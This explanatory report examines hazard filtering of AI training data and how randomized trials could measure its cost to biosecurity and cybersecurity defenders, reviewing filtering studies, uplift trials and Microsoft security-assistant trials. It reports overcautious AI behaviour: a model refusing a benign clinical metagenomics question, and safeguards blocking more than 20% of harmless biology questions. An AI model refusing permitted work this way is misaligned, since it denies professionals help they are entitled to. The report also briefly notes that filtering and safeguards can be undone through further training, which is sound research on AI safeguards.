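# Randomized trials of how hazard-filtered AI assistants affect defenders' work

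## Hazard filtering, defenders and the question a trial would answer

Hazard filtering is the removal of text about dangerous subjects, such as parts of virology or computer hacking, from an AI model's training data. Developers do it to keep the model from learning things that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous or break into a computer system. But the people who guard against outbreaks and intrusions need much of the same knowledge, and filtering removes it from their tools too. A randomized trial could measure how this loss affects their work by giving some of these professionals an assistant built on a filtered model, giving others a matching assistant with the knowledge left in, and comparing the work they produce. Nobody appears to have run such a trial yet.

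### What filtering takes out of a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its factual knowledge in a first stage of training called pretraining. The developer feeds it an enormous body of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to better predict each next token. Predicting text well requires factual knowledge, so a model trained on thousands of articles about influenza will complete a sentence about how the virus spreads more accurately than a model trained on none. A later stage, post-training, mostly shapes how the model uses its knowledge, including which requests it refuses.

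Filtering acts on the first stage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe their method in *Deep Ignorance*, one of the few detailed public accounts. They listed terms typical of writing on biological threats and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them. Their stronger filter deleted all the rest, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier scored the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those it rated harmless. They write that both versions "erred on the side of over-filtering". A paper on vaccine safety can share enough vocabulary with a weapons manual to be flagged by a word list, so some of the deleted documents were never hazardous.

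Filtering appeals to developers because the usual safeguards leave hazardous knowledge in the model. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and screen inputs and outputs, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* concedes that a determined attacker may still get past these measures. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for another 10,000 steps on biothreat-related text, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one on a test of that knowledge. Earlier post-training safeguards failed more than ten times sooner.

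That protection has limits. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences instead of prose, and undid the filtering of even their largest model with about $80 of computing. Still, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can release a model's weights at all, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary by the AI Security Institute, the British government body behind much of this research. Crook and Pannu (2026) report that more than 100 researchers at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting endorsed controls on the data used to train biological AI models.

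Outsiders cannot easily tell how much commercial assistants already depend on filtering. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It also quotes Stella Biderman, a senior author of *Deep Ignorance*, on how little the companies disclose. A hospital epidemiologist who gets a poor answer today cannot tell whether a filter caused it.

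### The same fact in two hands

Dual-use knowledge serves both protection and attack. For example, certain genetic changes help an animal influenza virus pass through the air between mammals. A public health laboratory that sequences viruses from a farm outbreak needs to recognise these changes so that it can raise the alarm, but someone who wanted to cause an outbreak would see the same findings as changes to aim for. O'Brien and colleagues reproduce a question on this subject from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that researchers use as a harmless stand-in for biothreat knowledge. A filter that works well by the standard of that test therefore removes knowledge that the surveillance laboratory uses.

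In cybersecurity the overlap is, if anything, greater. Suppose a widely used program mishandles a certain kind of input, which lets an outsider make it run their commands. An intruder needs to understand exactly how this works, and so does the engineer who has to reproduce the attack, check that the repair closes the hole and write a rule that detects attempts in the network logs. OpenAI describes the cyber safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models as an effort to hinder malicious use at scale while still allowing the daily work of securing systems. A company can attempt this on a live service, where it can see who asks for what and how often. Data filtering happens before the model has any users, so it can't draw on that information.

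A vetted defender is a professional in biosecurity, public health or cybersecurity whose identity and legitimate need someone has checked. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* suggests how much knowledge might depend on such a check. The organisation's experts wrote 542 biology prompts. They thought models should refuse 249 of them for everyone, answer 144 for anyone, and discuss the remaining 149 only with verified researchers.

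Filtering cannot make that last distinction by itself. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" for this reason: one training run yields one model with one set of capabilities, and a second version for a vetted laboratory would take a second, very expensive run. (Its GRAM method, which confines hazardous knowledge to removable modules, is an attempt to get both versions from one run.)

### Two views of the cost

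Critics expect filtering to slow legitimate professionals down or mislead them. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that it permanently destroys material with legitimate uses, because hazardous and benign knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They compared how one model internally represented hazardous questions and questions from an ordinary virology exam. About 43% of the exam questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Anthropic concedes, in discussing its own methods, that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

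The worry about misleading answers is based on a different experiment by Lee and colleagues. They took models that had been through "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, and asked them hazardous questions without multiple-choice options. One such model refused 0.4% of the questions and answered 91.2% incorrectly. On the ordinary virology questions it refused none, and its share of correct answers fell from 34.3% to 24.7%. This kind of failure is awkward for working professionals, who would at least know to look elsewhere after a refusal but get no such signal from a fluent wrong answer.

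This evidence is suggestive at best, because Lee and colleagues tested unlearning, which is different from filtering, and did not test a filtered model. Their untreated model already got 56.7% of the hazardous questions wrong, so much of the error existed before unlearning.

The effects of refusals are also easy to mistake for the effects of filtering. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports asking several assistants about a laboratory method for clinical metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and the open-weight models all answered. The comparison relied on one question and one expert grader, and the refusal came from a safeguard around the model. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than loosening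 a safeguard, which a company can do within days. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology prompts jumping from about 37% to 57% in early November.

Supporters of filtering expect the losses to be small for two main reasons. The first is that filtered models keep their general knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models at Anthropic, one of each pair on filtered data. Accuracy on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of what the model had above chance. The team found no significant drop on any of its tests of harmless ability. Researchers at EleutherAI, the non-profit group that trained the filtered Deep Ignorance models, write in a blog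 post also called *Deep Ignorance* that they were surprised deleting around a tenth of the data did so little damage elsewhere.

The other reason is that an assistant can look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a relevant paper, the models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. The researchers counted this as a weakness against attackers, but they also saw a use for it, because a company could open a database of dual-use knowledge to trusted users only. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could train the missing content back into a filtered model at reasonable cost, and that filtering is the safer option for now even though dual-use material makes it hard to get right. Much protective work may also not involve the removed material. *Enhancing biosecurity with language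 models* lists public health research, germ-killing ultraviolet light and metagenomic sequencing among the useful jobs that need not overlap with anything an attacker does.

Both reasons are weaker when the user is a defender. To check that knowledge of harmless biology survived filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions and left out virology and medical genomics, which overlapped too much with the hazardous test. That choice makes sense for testing a filter, but it means the reassuring result does not cover the two subjects nearest to a biodefender's work. Chen and colleagues saw the main damage from an over-aggressive filter in chemistry and biology.

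The results for protein models show how uneven the loss could be. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, a skill useful for anticipating how a virus will evolve. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it unchanged for other proteins. Most of that drop came from one family, the retroviruses. For the family that includes influenza, the change was a negligible 0.018. Filtering might therefore cause a serious loss for teams working on some viruses and no noticeable loss for teams working on others.

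EleutherAI compares its test to a search with perfect retrieval, in which the right passage is already on the page. An analyst in the middle of an outbreak first has to realise that there is something to search for, then find it and judge whether to trust it. Even a successful search takes time. If the assistant never mentions a possibility because it has no knowledge of it, the analyst may submit a report that is accurate but omits something important. But an experienced analyst may already know the missing fact and lose nothing. The dispute therefore depends on how often defenders need the removed material and how easily a skilled person with a search engine can replace it. Tests of models on their own cannot answer that because they don't measure what a skilled person would add.

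### What random assignment adds

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign participants to conditions. The groups or conditions are called arms, and the results they measure are called outcomes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), for instance, randomized 101 physicians in a study of clinical consultations with and without AI help.

For any task, a defender has two possible results, F with the filtered assistant and K with the full-knowledge assistant. The effect of filtering on that person is the difference K − F. But nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so researchers see only one of the two results and have to compare averages across people. If the defenders chose their own assistants, the most experienced virologists might all pick the full-knowledge one, and their experience would make its arm look better. Assigning assistants by coin toss spreads skill, motivation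 and typing speed evenly across the arms on average, so the gap between the two arm averages is a fair estimate of the average K − F. Some imbalance will remain by chance, and statistical analysis shows how large a gap chance alone could plausibly produce.

Random assignment can link a gap in defenders' work only to the assistant as a whole, not to filtering specifically. If the full-knowledge assistant is also newer or refuses less often, the estimated harm from filtering will include the effects of those differences.

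A defender trial would measure how much speed, accuracy and completeness defenders lose when they use a filtered assistant instead of a full-knowledge one. The participants would be vetted defenders in biosecurity, public health and cybersecurity carrying out realistic protective tasks, and the two assistants would otherwise be as similar as possible.

### The uplift trial in reverse

The defender trial borrows its design from the uplift trial, which measures how much access to AI changes what people can do, usually by comparing them with a group that has only internet access. Most uplift trials in biology are motivated by concern about misuse, so they measure how much AI adds to a potential misuser's ability. In a typical example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet.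 The defender trial would measure how much hazard filtering reduces defenders' ability to do their work.

A trial of defenders differs from an uplift trial in more than the direction of the expected effect. Both arms have an AI assistant, so the contrast is narrower, and the effect could well be smaller and harder to detect. The participants are also professionals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, and for the same reason a result from novices can't simply be reversed and applied to professionals. A virologist already knows many of the facts that a novice would have to ask for, which should make her loss smaller, but she also asks harder questions, closer to the literature that the filter deleted, which could make it larger.

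As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared defenders' work with filtered and unfiltered AI assistants. Researchers who build both kinds of model have so far tested them on exam questions or text prediction, while trials with professionals have compared AI with no AI. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that trusted users in medical research or biosecurity defence could benefit from a more knowledgeable assistant, but its experiments removed harmless stand-ins for hazardous material, such as Spanish text, so the size of that benefit is still unknown.

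The nearest published work is probably Mahato's *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which scored both the usefulness and the risk of dual-use biology assistants. Mahato studied safeguards around the models rather than gaps in their training data, and graded answers to benchmark questions rather than the work of people using the models. One result is still relevant to defenders. On 104 fresh pairs of questions, the safeguards intervened more often on the risky questions than on the harmless ones, but the share of harmless questions they interfered with exceeded the 20% limit Mahato had set in advance.

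## How biological misuse trials measure what AI adds

Trials of biological misuse follow a common template. Researchers recruit people, teach them to use an AI assistant, and randomly assign them to work with or without it. They block the tools each arm should not have and set tasks. Experts grade the results, and the researchers compare the arms. A defender trial could keep that sequence but would have to change most of the steps.

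Two studies from early 2024 set the template for these trials. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported on teams that played attackers and planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which individuals answered research questions with or without GPT-4. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered both too limited to be conclusive and more useful as guides to future research.

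Four more recent sources supply most of the evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a physical laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a Scale AI and SecureBio study of computer-based work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tests an unreleased Amazon model on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Anthropic ran its trial with trained biologists and published it in the system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

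| Trial | Participants | Tools compared | Work graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams of three | Internet; internet and a language model | Attack plans |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Internet; internet and GPT-4 | Written answers to five research tasks |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | 153 novices | Internet; internet and models from three companies | Laboratory products, over eight weeks |
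| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet; internet and several models | Answers and code for eight sets of test problems |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little training, 139 of them in biology | Internet search; an unreleased model | Attack plans |
| Anthropic | 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet; Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Mythos Preview | A written virology protocol |

### What the people who run these trials report

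Much practical knowledge about such trials is never published. To collect some of it for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, another RAND study, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they approached. The interviews covered 16 studies of how AI changes human performance. Six were mainly about biology, and the rest were about cybersecurity, software, medicine and other fields. Three of the studies will probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns.

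All but one of the studies were randomized trials comparing people with and without AI. They had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, or about 55 per arm in a two-arm trial. These figures cover only the studies whose authors agreed to talk, most of them in the United States and only one at an AI company, so the median for the whole field could differ.

Paskov and colleagues sorted the difficulties into nine groups:

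- measuring something that resembles the real activity
- choosing what to compare AI with
- recruiting the right people
- participants' uneven skill with AI
- models that change during the study
- leaks between the arms
- participants' expectations
- secrecy about methods
- applying a result to later models and years

They judged that only one problem, the changing models, had little precedent in older trials. Medicine and economics already offer at least partial guidance on the others.

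The practitioners also proposed remedies, including shared libraries of tasks, agreed conventions for control groups, fixed model versions and restricted access to sensitive findings. Some suggested using AI agents to pilot a study cheaply, or analyzing the unusually detailed chat logs afterwards to see what participants did. Paskov and colleagues describe these remedies as early attempts, and overall they advise basing policy on several studies with different designs instead of a single trial.

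### Recruiting and training

Most misuse trials recruit people who know little about the subject. Active Site advertised around Boston and accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques; about four in five were undergraduates. Gupta and colleagues required their biology participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but not to have finished a degree in the field. They invited more than 7,000 people across the four kinds of weapon and ended up with 527 participants.

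A defender trial would drop the maximum and raise the minimum. Paskov and colleagues heard repeatedly that every misuse trial relies on stand-ins because nobody can recruit real attackers. A defender trial would avoid this problem, since outbreak analysts and security engineers can volunteer. Their time is expensive, however. One practitioner who studied legal work settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Replacing analysts with graduate students would also save money, but it would give up the main advantage of studying defenders. OpenAI did recruit and vet 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience for supervised sessions of up to five hours.

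A defender trial can use almost the same training. Active Site gave all participants four hours of general instruction in using language models before assigning them to arms, so the instruction could not differ between arms. Skill with AI matters, and one of the practitioners expected someone who had never used it to gain little at first and perhaps much more six months later. But training that makes defenders unusually careful, for example by teaching them to verify every answer, may shrink the loss that the trial is meant to measure. The instruction should resemble what their employers normally provide.

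### Assigning people and restricting their tools

Active Site had an independent statistician assign participants at random, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. A defender trial could do the same within groups of similar specialty and experience, so that one arm does not get most of the senior virologists.

Two other trials had people work under more than one condition, and both designs have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues had ten participants without science backgrounds alternate between AI and no AI from task to task. This allows each person's results with and without AI to be compared, but the fixed order makes the next condition predictable. The other 47 participants, who had scientific training and could program, each worked under a single condition. Gupta and colleagues had one group plan without the model on the first day and revise the same plan with it on the second.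 No group revised its plans without the model, so an improvement on the second day could have come from the model or from the extra day's work. Their rules partly guard against this problem, because a positive verdict also required better plans from people who had used the model from the start. A proper crossover design, in which each participant works under both conditions, would use different tasks and a random order.

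Random assignment may sometimes be impossible. Paskov and colleagues report one practitioner's suggestion to study staged product launches, in which a company gives some users access before others for reasons unrelated to their ability. A developer gradually opening a full-knowledge assistant to vetted laboratories could collect evidence this way, but it would have to show that the laboratories given early access were not simply the most capable.

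The rules on tools vary most between trials. Contamination occurs when participants use AI or information that their arm is not supposed to have. The main concern in a misuse trial is that the internet arm will use a chatbot. Active Site blocked AI websites and the AI summaries in search engines, on participants' laptops and on the network. It also blocked email and messaging, and let people read online forums but not post. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They recorded every AI request on their own platform but could not see AI use elsewhere. They reasoned that participants had little reason to cheat because they were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers.

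In a defender trial, both arms have an assistant, and the main threat to the comparison is that participants will use another one. They could get the fact that the filter removed by asking a commercial chatbot a single question. Researchers would have to block outside AI tools in both arms, including AI search summaries, but leave ordinary search, databases and journals open to measure how well those replace the missing knowledge. It is harder to decide whether participants may consult colleagues. Active Site wanted to simulate a novice learning alone, but an analyst puzzled by a viral sequence would normally phone someone. Forbidding the call may overstate the loss from filtering, but if researchers allow it, they have to make sure the colleague is not in the other arm. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they keep arms apart with staggered schedules, and that an "amnesty" after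 the study encourages people to admit to breaking the rules.

Defender trials also need stricter control over model versions. Active Site gave its AI arm new models as companies released them, on days 28 and 35, which suits a study of what current AI can do for a novice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began refusing more requests after an update. If that happened to only one of the assistants in a defender trial, the change could be mistaken for an effect of filtering, so both should stay fixed until the last participant has finished.

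### Setting and grading the work

A trial of defenders needs new tasks, but Active Site's way of setting them is worth keeping. Participants received an objective, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no protocol. They had to work out how to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Each task had a criterion for success and an earlier milestone for partial success. Defenders could likewise receive a sample's sequencing data and a question from a health department, then decide for themselves what to look up.

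The amount of background material participants receive may affect how much AI appears to help. On seven of the eight sets of problems used by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI did better than those without it. On the eighth, a long virology design exercise, the average scores were 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. Everyone attempting that exercise had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task one of reading rather than searching. Some model refusals and a section accidentally left out of the participants' instructions make the result harder to interpret. It is still consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtered models answer well when given the right abstract. A defender trial that supplies the crucial paper with each task could therefore make filtering appear harmless to defenders' work.

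OpenAI's study already used the outcomes a defender trial would need. Graders who did not know whether a person had used the model scored accuracy from 1 to 10 by whether an answer included all the key steps, and completeness by whether it included the details needed to carry them out. The researchers used participants' records to measure time spent. But OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer, and warned that higher completeness scores might partly reflect how much people wrote down. This bias should be smaller in a defender trial, because people in both arms can paste in a chatbot's prose.

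Other trials handled disagreement and serious mistakes more carefully. Gupta and colleagues collected four to six expert ratings of each plan and added another judge when two scores differed by at least three points on an 11-point scale. Anthropic graded protocols out of 96 points and separately counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each contained, any one of which would make the procedure fail. A similar count would suit defensive work, since one missed mutation can outweigh everything an outbreak report gets right. Active Site hid participants' assignments from the analysts so that they could not adjust the analysis to favour one arm.

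### What the comparisons found

AI had the smallest effect in the trial run in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production, against 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had registered this comparison in advance as the main outcome. Because so few people succeeded, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI being either a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

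Finer measures mostly favoured AI. The AI arm had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably cell culture (69% against 55%), although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. It also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the four tasks after the initial liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI arm had completed 21 of them. (Active Site's summary for general readers counts 16 out of 17.)

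The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. Because they added this analysis after seeing how rare completions were, it deserves less weight than the registered comparison.

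The step-by-step record is probably the most useful part of this work for a defender trial. Nearly all the novices failed the full sequence, which left little room for a difference between the arms to show, and the same problem would arise if nearly all professionals finished their tasks, as they might. The record also separates speed from accuracy. In the DNA assembly task, the AI arm submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet arm but was about equally likely to have asked for the right ones.

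The effect was much larger on text and computer problems. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their figure of "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of being right with and without AI; the share of right answers was about three and a half times as high with AI. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets with expert results, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which means many novices weren't getting as much from the assistant as they could have.

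Gupta and colleagues used a stricter standard and found no material uplift in biology. They counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Of the four kinds of weapon, only radiological weapons met this standard, and Amazon no longer found material uplift for them when it retested after adding safeguards. Expert graders rated the model's instruction expert-level in 19% of the biological cases, so an assistant can evidently give expert-level instruction without making its users' finished work much better.

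The two studies with trained biologists point toward some benefit. In OpenAI's trial, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it, on ten-point scales. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher than students without it. None of these gains was statistically significant, and neither group saved time. In Anthropic's trial, biologists who had 16 hours to write a protocol with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at 1.8 failures or fewer, and the average was well above that.

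Anthropic also had ten biologists use the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they averaged 6.6 failures. Of all the trials here, this comes closest to the comparison a defender trial needs, in which professionals do the same task with two different assistants. But such a comparison is fragile with about a dozen people per group. In an earlier round, biologists using the still older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. They had four days instead of three, which may explain the difference, but so may chance.

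Developers' own trials have usually been small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, which had groups of eight to ten people. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, urged the company to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

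### Why novice results do not predict experts' losses

If AI adds little to what people can do, removing some of its knowledge might seem to cost them little. Even for the same person and the same task, this does not follow. Let I be the person's result with the internet alone, and let K and F again be the results with the full-knowledge and filtered assistants. Then

K − F = (K − I) − (F − I).

An uplift trial estimates K − I, what a full-knowledge assistant adds to the internet. The loss from filtering also depends on F − I, what the filtered assistant adds. If the full-knowledge assistant raises a score by 10 points and the filtered one raises it by 8, the loss is 2 points. But if the filtered assistant gives confident wrong answers that bring the score 3 points below the internet-only score, the loss is 13 points. Adding a third arm with only the internet would let a defender trial measure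 both differences, but it would require more participants.

Novices and experts also struggle with different things. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Reading more about viruses would not have fixed their handling of cells. An expert who interprets viral sequences does not have that problem, but may be held up by the lack of a fact that the filter removed.

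*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* suggests that people with domain knowledge can ask sharper questions and recognise wrong answers, while novices often cannot. Experts could therefore lose more when an assistant is filtered, because they ask sharper questions, but they are also better able to catch a filtered assistant's wrong guesses. Several of the specialists who probed Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic concluded that it was most helpful in areas the user knew least about. One of them cautioned that this impression might arise partly because people miss mistakes outside their own field. If so, a defender working just beyond her specialty is most exposed to a filtered assistant's errors.

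There is little direct evidence on whether experts have more to lose from filtering than novices do. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, but only the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the difference could have come from the model. Active Site found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but everyone in its trial was close to a beginner.

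Even if an assistant had the same relative effect on everyone, its practical effect would depend on where people start. The odds ratio of 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues would raise a 5% chance of a right answer to about 18%. For example, a competent analyst with a 50% chance on a hard problem would rise to about 81%, a gain of 31 percentage points, while a specialist with a 95% chance on a familiar problem would gain only 4 points, to about 99%.

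## What trials with security staff and software developers have found

The existing trials most similar to a defender trial come from cybersecurity. Microsoft ran most of them to measure the benefits of its own products, so the researchers had reason to hope for large gains. But most participants do this kind of work professionally, and the trials measured their speed and accuracy.

### Sorting phishing emails

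Large companies ask their staff to report suspicious emails. Analysts in the security operations center, the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks, then pick out the real phishing attempts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that does a first round of this sorting, labeling each email malicious or harmless and adding a short explanation.

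Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three arms. Everyone judged 25 emails drawn from real reports by Microsoft employees. The 52 analysts in the control arm saw them in random order, without AI. Another 56 first saw the emails that the agent considered malicious, with its verdicts and explanations. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts, and did not know that an AI had arranged the queue.

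The headline result, that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a calculation. No one worked at that rate in the trial, where all three arms went through all 25 emails. The analysts who saw verdicts took about 11% less time than the control arm, a difference that chance could easily explain. Bono used the analysts' times and accuracy on each kind of email to calculate how they would perform with the commercial product, which closes the emails it considers harmless so that analysts never open them.

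About 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst without the agent opens eight or nine emails for every malicious one, while an analyst with an agent that never makes a mistake opens only malicious ones. Bono also calculated a pessimistic case, in which 20% of emails are malicious, 20% of the agent's alarms are false and the agent misses 20% of the malicious emails. In that case, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

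To find out where the gain came from, Bono applied the same rule to the analysts who had seen no verdicts. Their results imply that 83% of the gain comes from having fewer emails to read and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

The reported 77% improvement in accuracy depends on the same assumptions. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of an analyst's alarms that are correct with the share of malicious emails caught. The score rose from 0.53 to 0.93, but false alarms are impossible if the agent makes no errors and the analyst sees only what it flags. With the less accurate agent, the score improved by 48%, and the share of malicious emails caught did not change significantly.

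The result most relevant to hazard filtering is that the agent's mistakes made analysts more likely to miss a malicious email. In each queue, Bono planted a malicious email that the agent appeared to have cleared, with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict had been warned that about one in twenty of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, but they still missed this email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control arm. A filtered assistant that fails to recognise a threat and reassures the analyst could have a similar effect.

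Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested another Microsoft agent with 162 administrators who manage the rules for signing in to company systems. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate overall and needed 43% less time to reach the same accuracy. They were 18% more accurate when planning the gradual introduction of a new rule and 204% more accurate when looking for missing protections. The 204% gain was from a low base, as administrators without the agent scored 0.15 out of 1 on that task, and even those with it scored only 0.46.

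### Novices and professionals

Microsoft's earlier trials tested Security Copilot, an assistant built into its security software. Far better models have since appeared, so the exact gains are mostly of historical interest, but the comparison between novices and professionals is still useful.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested 149 people without security expertise in late 2023, then 147 professionals. Half of each group had Copilot. Participants in both groups investigated simulated ransomware and email fraud attacks. They analyzed the attackers' scripts, answered questions about what had happened and how to respond, and wrote a summary.

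| Average score | Novices without Copilot | Novices with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary, out of 15 | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |
| Writing quality, out of 5 | 2.86 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 2.96 |

On the multiple-choice questions, Copilot raised novices' accuracy by 35% and professionals' by 7%. Edelman and colleagues point out that professionals start from a higher level, so they have less room to improve. The two groups' gains in speed were much closer, with novices finishing 26% faster and professionals 23% faster at equal accuracy. An assistant may therefore help an experienced analyst work faster even when accuracy barely improves, and a trial that measured only accuracy would miss most of the benefit.

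The results for the summaries are harder to interpret. Novices included more of the key facts than professionals did, even without Copilot, perhaps because professionals write more briefly. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary, and the language model that graded the summaries did not check for unsupported claims.

Professionals took 26% longer with Copilot on the questions about how to respond. This was the shortest task, and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open. Microsoft left this slowdown out of its promotional sheet, *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, which calls the findings "astounding". The professionals had to work without their usual tools, so the group without Copilot probably performed worse than it would on a normal working day.

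In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024), 181 people did tasks such as finding out why a user could not sign in. Those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. They included 146% more of the relevant facts in written answers, but their 12% advantage on multiple-choice questions was not statistically significant. Less experienced administrators appeared to gain more, but this difference was not significant either.

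A university study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), found a sharper divide between novices and experts in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders use it to analyze malware and find vulnerabilities. The researchers recruited 24 experts and 24 novices, each of whom solved one challenge with an AI assistant and another without.

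Novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98% with AI, to the experts' level, according to EURECOM's summary of *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025). Experts' overall rate did not change significantly. They identified well-known algorithms up to two or three times faster, but often spent the saved time on unfamiliar parts of the program. In about a fifth of sessions, participants pursued false leads from the assistant, such as nonexistent vulnerabilities. This made them take up to twice as long, and experts were among the most affected.

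An average over a whole task could therefore hide two opposite effects of filtering on experts. They could lose a shortcut if the assistant no longer recognises an attack technique, but save time if it also stops suggesting vulnerabilities that aren't there. The study did not test this, because all participants used ordinary models.

### Evidence from outside Microsoft's laboratory

Laboratory trials leave out much of what happens in a working security team. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), another Microsoft study, used records of live operations at more than 150 organizations. Incidents took about 30% less time to resolve in the third month after an organization adopted Microsoft's AI tool. But the organizations chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may have been improving in other ways. The researchers accept that their data cannot show that AI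 caused the change.

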